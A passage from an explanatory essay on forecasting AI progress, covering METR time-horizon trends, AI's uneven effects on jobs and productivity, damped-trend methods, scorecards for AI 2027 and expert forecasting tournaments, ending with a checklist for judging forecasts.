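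OpenAI expects the same in its own work, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so researchers may not do even this part of the job unaided for long.

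### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He based the forecast on a real trend, the very rapid improvement of image-recognition programs. If that trend had carried over directly to employment, few radiologists would be left by now.

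The number of radiologists grew. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had risen 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. American residency programs offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, according to an essay by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Hinton told Lohr that he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

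The largest omission was the work radiologists do besides interpreting images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as consulting other doctors and supervising scans and trainees. Even a program that read every image instantly would have made these radiologists only $1/0.64$, or about 1.6, times as fast. Hospitals also needed regulators' approval for each program and someone to take responsibility for its mistakes.

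The forecast also assumed that the amount of work would stay the same. As with computing's use of electricity, the result depends on how strongly demand responds to price, $\varepsilon$. If a technology makes workers $u$ times faster and the price of their service falls by the same factor, the number of workers changes by a factor of

$$u^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

With workers 2.2 times as fast, employment falls by about a third if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and rises by almost half if it is 1.5. Doctors order more scans as scans get cheaper and quicker, and an aging population needs more of them anyway. We can't tell from the record so far what would happen if AI took over the other 64% of the job.

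### Call centers and the Philippines

Call center employment has fallen slowly, although the work seems easier to automate. Customers often have simple questions, and an AI model can answer in any language at any hour, so someone who extrapolated from chatbots' abilities in 2023 might have expected most of the jobs to be gone within a few years. By October 2026, worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). That is a decline of about 2% a year.

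The opposite forecast, that employment would keep growing, was also wrong. Employment had grown for more than a decade before it began to fall. It would now be about 13% below a trend of 3% annual growth, for example, so the fall from the peak may understate the change. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. The timing is consistent with AI having contributed to the decline but doesn't prove that it did.

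In the Philippines, the outsourcing industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure includes both call-center jobs and other outsourced office work. A plausible explanation is that companies were still moving work to countries with lower wages, where a chatbot saves less money. A forecast based only on AI capability leaves out wages, the movement of work between countries, and the difficult or angry calls that companies still pass to a person.

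Many employers don't trust the technology yet. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May that the record time horizon METR had just measured for Claude Mythos Preview would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. In April, The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* found only anecdotal evidence of job losses to AI outside the technology industry. It compared AI with the pocket calculator, which could add faster than any accountant in the 1960s but did not replace accountants. Unlike calculators, which never learned the rest of an accountant's job, AI models keep taking on new tasks.

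### Output per hour

If AI were transforming the whole economy, each hour of work would produce more. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. METR's line rises almost sevenfold a year, so treating it as a forecast of productivity would have predicted a boom that hasn't appeared in these figures.

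The main factor left out is that AI so far speeds up only a small share of national work. Suppose 5% of all working hours were in jobs that AI had made 2.2 times faster. National output per hour would rise by only 2.8%, or less than 1% a year if the change took three years to spread. An increase that small could easily be lost in the ordinary ups and downs of productivity. So the 2.1% rules out a boom but doesn't rule out some effect from AI.

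Companies also have to reorganize before they benefit, which takes working hours at first. American factories could buy electricity from central stations from the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. The statistics available in 1910 therefore showed little of the effect electricity would have within about fifteen years. AI may spread faster because customers don't need to build anything new, but if an office requires three signatures on every document, using AI to write the documents won't remove that delay.

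### Faster than expected inside AI companies

Forecasters have also underestimated effects by putting too much weight on bottlenecks. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic, mostly from AI, and even the low end of its range matches the top of Greenblatt's.

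Use grew even faster. Before June, agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours in total than the research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day of human labor. In October they worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Use therefore doubled about every six weeks, roughly three times as fast as METR's time horizon, so a forecast of use based on capability would have been much too low. Agent hours are an input to research, and OpenAI cautions that research progress won't keep pace with them. Some signs do suggest an effect on people's work. Attendance fell during the year at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

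Adoption can jump like this because people almost never use an agent that takes more time to check than it saves, but a modest improvement can make it worth using for hundreds of tasks at once. AI companies also face few of the obstacles that slowed the change in radiology. A hospital that wants to rely on an image reader has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, while an OpenAI researcher can start four more agents the same afternoon.

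## Combining the factors into a forecast, and judging forecasts by their record

To put a date on an AI milestone, a forecaster has to combine the trend with the factors that might speed it up or slow it down, from chip shortages to the use of AI in research. One example is the date when a model reaches a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, on software tasks like METR's.

### From a trend line to a range of dates

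The forecaster starts by defining precisely what to forecast, because milestones that sound alike can be decades apart. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines. A 2,000-hour horizon is much less ambiguous, although METR may never have enough year-long tasks to measure it directly.

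The forecaster then fits the trend over several windows. Extended from the 16-hour reading in May 2026, the trend reaches the milestone in early 2028, November 2028 or early 2030, depending on which of METR's three doubling times the forecaster uses. The November 2028 date comes from the middle one, 131 days.

Next the forecaster splits the trend into its causes and lists what could change each one. Every item needs a direction, a size, a starting date and a probability. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

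| Factor | Effect on the trend | When it starts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | 1.5 times the old rate | Already | 40% |
| AI speeds up AI research a lot | 2 times the old rate | Already | 20% |
| Compute grows more slowly | Half the rate | January 2028 | 50% |
| Governments or companies slow development | One year lost | Before the milestone | 30% |
| They slow it much more | Three years lost | Before the milestone | 10% |

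The table has three outcomes for AI's help with research, two for compute and three for politics, or 18 combinations. The dates in this paragraph leave politics out. With no extra help from AI, the milestone arrives in November 2028, or in September 2029 if compute slows. If AI's help raises progress to 1.5 times the old rate, the milestone arrives in January 2028, before a compute slowdown could have much effect. At twice the old rate, it arrives in August 2027.

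Adding the political delays and multiplying the probabilities gives a median of November 2028, with an 80% range from August 2027 to September 2030. These steps added the three-year range but left the median the same as in the straight-line extrapolation, because the factors that speed up progress happen to cancel the ones that slow it.

With more factors, a computer can draw a value for each factor, calculate the resulting date, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often each date comes up. The draws shouldn't all be independent, because political delays are more likely when progress is fast.

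The most common mistake is to count one limiting factor twice. Suppose a chip shortage would cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to 3.5-fold a year. A forecaster who then cuts the growth factor by another 30% for high chip prices has counted the shortage twice, because the shortage is what raises the prices. Growth comes out at 2.45-fold a year, and after five years the forecast is too low by a factor of about six. One safeguard is to assign each factor to a single term in the compute identity (spending, price-performance, share or length of run). If two factors are assigned to the same term, the forecaster needs a reason to think they are separate events.

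The model may also be wrong. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each adjust their simulation's results by hand. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. Halstead thought the simulation's 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%. Lifland had similarly moved the median of the group's earlier model from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

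A forecast is more useful if the forecaster states what would change it. In the example, the horizon measured in June 2027 should be about 130 hours on the old trend, 370 hours at 1.5 times the rate and 1,060 hours at twice the rate. Readers could then drop some of the scenarios long before 2028. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments should prompt a revision. For instance, they recommend that planners revisit any late date once AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.

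Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in the same way. It defines the prediction precisely enough to test, works out what would have to happen in the preceding months for it to come true, and puts the probability at about 6%.

### Damped trends

Often a forecaster expects growth to slow but can't say what will slow it, or when. A damped trend handles this by shrinking the growth rate by a fixed proportion each period:

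$$\hat{x}_{h} = \ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b$$

Here $\ell$ is the current level, $b$ is the current growth per period, $h$ is the number of periods ahead and $\phi$ (phi) sets the damping. The bracket adds up to $\phi(1-\phi^h)/(1-\phi)$. The forecast is a straight line when $\phi$ is 1 and stays at $\ell$ when $\phi$ is 0. Values in between give a curve that levels off at $\ell + \phi b/(1-\phi)$. A value above 1 makes growth accelerate, which Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, call "probably a dangerous option" for automatic use.

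For training compute, the level is the logarithm of the compute used in the largest training run. Fivefold growth each year adds 0.7 orders of magnitude annually. The table uses $\phi = 0.85$.

| Years ahead | Straight line | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 orders (5-fold) | 0.6 orders (3.9-fold) |
| 5 | 3.5 orders (3,100-fold) | 2.2 orders (160-fold) |
| 10 | 7 orders (10 million-fold) | 3.2 orders (1,500-fold) |
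| Eventually | no ceiling | 4 orders (9,000-fold) |

The two forecasts are close after one year but differ by a factor of more than 6,000 after ten. The ceiling in the last row is unrealistic, because chips would keep getting cheaper even if spending stopped growing. A better version keeps the 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance constant and damps only the remaining growth, which gives 2.5 orders of magnitude after five years and 4 after ten.

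Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. They hid the end of each series, forecast it with and without damping, and measured the average percentage error.

| Periods ahead | Straight line | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |
| All | 18.1% | 16.2% |

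The median error fell much less, from 8.8% to 8.4%, so damping mostly helped by preventing some very large errors. Later comparisons supported the method, and Gardner quotes a 2008 review that called it a "benchmark forecasting method for all others to beat".

These results support damping AI trends less than they seem to. Only 181 of the series were yearly, and their forecasts went no more than six years ahead. In a subset that Gardner and McKenzie examined more closely, most of the yearly series had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy hardly changed. A rival method that damped every series gave forecasts well below the actual figures when the trend was strong. AI compute and time horizons also have strong yearly trends.

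The damping parameter $\phi$ applies per period, so its effect depends on how long a period is. *Trend methods*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, recommends keeping $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98. A value of 0.98 a month compounds to 0.78 a year, which damps the trend more than 0.85 a year does.

### Choosing the amount of damping

Past growth rates are one guide to $\phi$. The world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and is now growing 2.5-fold a year. On a log scale, the growth rate has fallen by about half in three years, which implies a $\phi$ of 0.8. That is probably too low, because 2023 was an exceptional year.

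A forecast built from causes can also guide the choice of $\phi$. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year through 2028 and then 1.4-fold a year, as it might if spending stays flat. Total growth over ten years then matches a damped trend with $\phi$ at about 0.81. If spending instead doubles every year after 2028, the matching $\phi$ is about 0.94. So 0.85 is a reasonable, slightly cautious choice for compute. A forecaster who sets $\phi$ this way and then subtracts the spending slowdown would count it twice, since the damping already represents it.

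Past data can also show whether damping would have helped. The next table applies $\phi = 0.85$ to three AI trends, including the 3.4-month doubling of 2018.

| Forecast | Growth rate used | Straight line | Damped trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, October 2017 to July 2025 | 11.5-fold a year | 170 million-fold | 20,000-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Largest training run, mid-2020 to July 2025 | 7-fold a year | 20,000-fold | 500-fold | 1,700-fold |
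| Longest METR time horizon, March 2023 to February 2026 | 3.6-fold a year | 43-fold | 16-fold | 180-fold |

Damping would have greatly improved both compute forecasts but made the time-horizon forecast worse, because that trend sped up. Three cases prove little, and the growth rates for the second and third come from later measurements that a forecaster at the time didn't have. The difference still makes sense, because larger training runs cost more, which is a self-correcting factor. A longer time horizon creates no comparable obstacle, and better models may help to produce the next ones.

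If a self-reinforcing factor dominates, damping the trend moves the forecast in the wrong direction. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this could happen with AI but doesn't settle the matter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one skeptic as saying that the published report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR also wants far more concrete evidence.

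Setting $\phi$ slightly above 1 is a poor way to allow for acceleration. At 1.1, the formula turns fivefold annual growth in compute into more than a trillionfold increase in ten years, which nobody could pay for. It is better to keep damped and accelerating futures as separate scenarios and give each a probability, because averaging them into one curve would describe a future that neither side expects.

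### Trend lines against experts

Trend lines and expert judgment can be compared most fairly on energy technologies, because people have forecast costs both ways and the actual costs are now known. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compares forecasts for six technologies with their actual costs in 2019. The trend models' ranges included the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central estimates were closer. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges, at least when forecasting costs for 2030.

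Experts are also overconfident outside energy. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that many reviews of past forecasts have found actual costs and performance falling outside experts' ranges too often.

The energy study used two kinds of trend model. One assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on past data for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, with the yearly version close behind. The two give similar forecasts while production grows steadily, but diverge if production slows. A forecaster who expects chip sales to level off should therefore expect the price of computing to fall more slowly.

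Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all six technologies, probably because government policies and markets changed the whole energy sector, and a trend line fitted before such a change can't account for it.

### Solar power and the line bent too early

The best-known underestimates are the International Energy Agency's projections of solar power. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's yearly outlooks with actual installations. The agency's main scenario repeatedly assumed that the world would keep installing about as many panels each year as it just had, but installations grew rapidly. Each new outlook started from the higher figure and again assumed that yearly installations would stay about the same.

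A study of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were far too low. A cautious method works for total demand, which changes slowly, but fails for a small, fast-growing part of it.

Social pressure may explain some of the error. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. Solar did face real obstacles at times. Prices rose in early 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, had become very expensive. That did not end the trend, since the world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*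 (2026).

In the agency's 2025 outlook, solar additions again stay flat, averaging 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, pv magazine reports. The scenario behind this projection assumes no new policies and growing difficulty in connecting solar power to the grid. The 2025 figure is already 12% above that average.

A record of errors in the same direction is a good reason to shift a forecast, but it doesn't prove that the agency is wrong again, and the new forecast still needs to be checked against grids, land and demand. In a comment under pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), one reader called the agency wrong "every single year" and predicted another 8 to 9 terawatts by the end of 2030. To reach that total, annual additions would have to grow roughly 35% a year from 605 gigawatts.

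### Cotra's revision

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record at the time was about five hours. In February, METR measured roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

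Cotra's original median was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days leads to about 21 hours at the end of 2026, and 165 days, METR's estimate at the time for growth since 2023, leads to 27. The range was weaker. METR's revised doubling times of 131 and 89 days would lead to about 42 and 115 hours, so Cotra's 80th percentile allowed for only a modest speed-up.

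The revision may be too large. If the 16-hour horizon measured in May doubles every 131 days, it will reach about 54 hours at the end of the year, and even doubling every 89 days would bring it to slightly less than 100. One reason Cotra expected so much more is that long projects are often collections of shorter tasks. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on a project of any size by dividing it up. In that case, horizons measured in one person's working time would rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability.

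### Scoring AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to score because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by the same authors, estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, partly because nearly half of them concern compute. The authors preferred to average by category.

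To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the scenario. If an event comes $\Delta$ months after publication in the scenario and the world moves at a fraction $p$ of the predicted pace, it arrives after

$$\frac{\Delta}{p}$$

months. AI 2027 has coding fully automated at about the start of 2027, some 20 months after publication. At 65% of the pace this moves to late 2027, and at 60% to early 2028. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%.

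This assumes the pace will stay the same, which is doubtful for a scenario in which progress accelerates. AI 2027's boldest claims are about 2027 itself, when AI research is supposed to speed up sharply. Progress through 2025 could look much the same even if that never happens.

Critics have also attacked the model behind the scenario. It included curves in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before, and people chose many of its settings by hand. Such a curve largely determines the forecast in advance. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6 years, whatever the starting horizon. With 5% instead of 10%, they take 7.2 years. Defenders reply that the curves were a check on conclusions the forecasters had reached in other ways. That fairly describes how people forecast,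 but it means the curves add little independent support.

The published graph also contained an error, because its line did not match the model's actual central forecast. METR's time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown by the line, but at 1.04 times the pace of the central forecast. A reader could honestly report that progress was far behind the forecast or about on schedule, depending on which of the two they used.

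The group's newer method relies less on time horizons. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated when the speed-up reached 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. But Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up is 1.04, which would push the date to 2030.

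Kokotajlo got almost the same date from two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on time horizons. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because one person chose the settings for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views.

The group changed its forecast again in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

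The group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a bad forecast is better than defending it, but a date that can move by a year or more within a few months needs a range at least that wide. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November revision went slightly too far and puts the chance for 2027 a little below 50%. He also points out that small changes in acceleration move these dates a great deal. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google, which show real work lagging far behind the scenario, are a reason for even more caution.

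### Expert panels whose forecasts have come due

Panels usually give probabilities, which need a different kind of score. The most common is the Brier score, the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

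Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. On this question, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' was about 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

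Forecasting panels don't always underestimate AI progress. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. According to Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the questions were meant to track the kind of future AI 2027 describes.

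Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not do as well on long-term ones. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. Short-term forecasters may also learn that things usually change slowly, and then apply that lesson to AI.

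Evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts is limited. Sempere cites Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead, but also a later study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. A low score means little without a simple rule to compare it with. If an event happens 5% of the time, for example, anyone who always answers 5% scores below 0.05. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that the tournament's 2030 questions will help show whether people who were accurate over three years stay accurate over eight.

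### When a new source of growth takes over

In many of these underestimates, skeptics correctly identified a limit, but growth continued because a new source replaced the old one. American oil wells ran down, and then companies learned to drill shale. Ships stopped getting much faster, but travelers switched to planes. In AI, scores from non-reasoning models fell well behind the record once reasoning models arrived.

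The mistake is easy to make because an obstacle is visible now, while a way around it may not exist yet. A forecaster who carefully studies the known causes can therefore be less accurate than one who extends the trend line. This is a good reason to give the plain trend some weight even after finding a convincing limit.

The pattern can fail in several ways. Some quantities have a ceiling that no new method can raise, such as the share of people who catch a disease or the share of compute that goes to one training run. Sometimes people stop wanting more. World population growth has slowed for about sixty years, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. The replacement may also cost too much, as Concorde did.

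The replacement can also arrive late. Shale came far too late to help anyone planning for the 1980s. AI went through two long slumps in funding and interest, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, although chess programs kept improving through both. People's memory is also selective, since they tell the story of shale more often than the stories of technologies that stalled and never recovered.

A forecaster can include the pattern of growth stopping and then resuming as a waiting time. Suppose a limit stops growth in 2028, and each year there is a 20% chance that a new source of growth replaces the old one. The median wait is about three years, but there is an 11% chance that growth still hasn't resumed after ten. Including this wait adds a long tail of late dates to the forecast without moving the middle of the range very far.

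A replacement is most likely when many people are looking for one, have money to try different approaches, and want a result rather than a particular method. AI capability fits this description well at present, but training compute fits it less well because it depends on a few chipmakers and on budgets that can't keep multiplying. A fall in AI investment would make a quick replacement less likely for both, since it would also cut the search for new methods.

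### A checklist for someone else's forecast

- Find the definition of the milestone, and check that two people who disagree about AI could use it to agree on whether the milestone had arrived.
- Ask which years the forecaster fitted, and how far the date moves if the line starts elsewhere.
- Convert the end of the line into dollars, electricity or people, and see whether the total is possible.
- Look for factors in both directions. A forecast that lists only brakes, or only accelerators, is incomplete.
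- Check that each factor appears once, including any that a damped trend or recent data already cover.
- Check that the range widens with distance, as Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors do.
- See whether the date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If so, it is a forecast of what is technically possible, and the actual date may be later.
- Look for a prediction about the next year or so, and for a result that would change the forecaster's mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by 2027, lists the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.
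- Look up earlier forecasts made by the same person or with the same method. If the errors all fall on one side, move the new date the other way.
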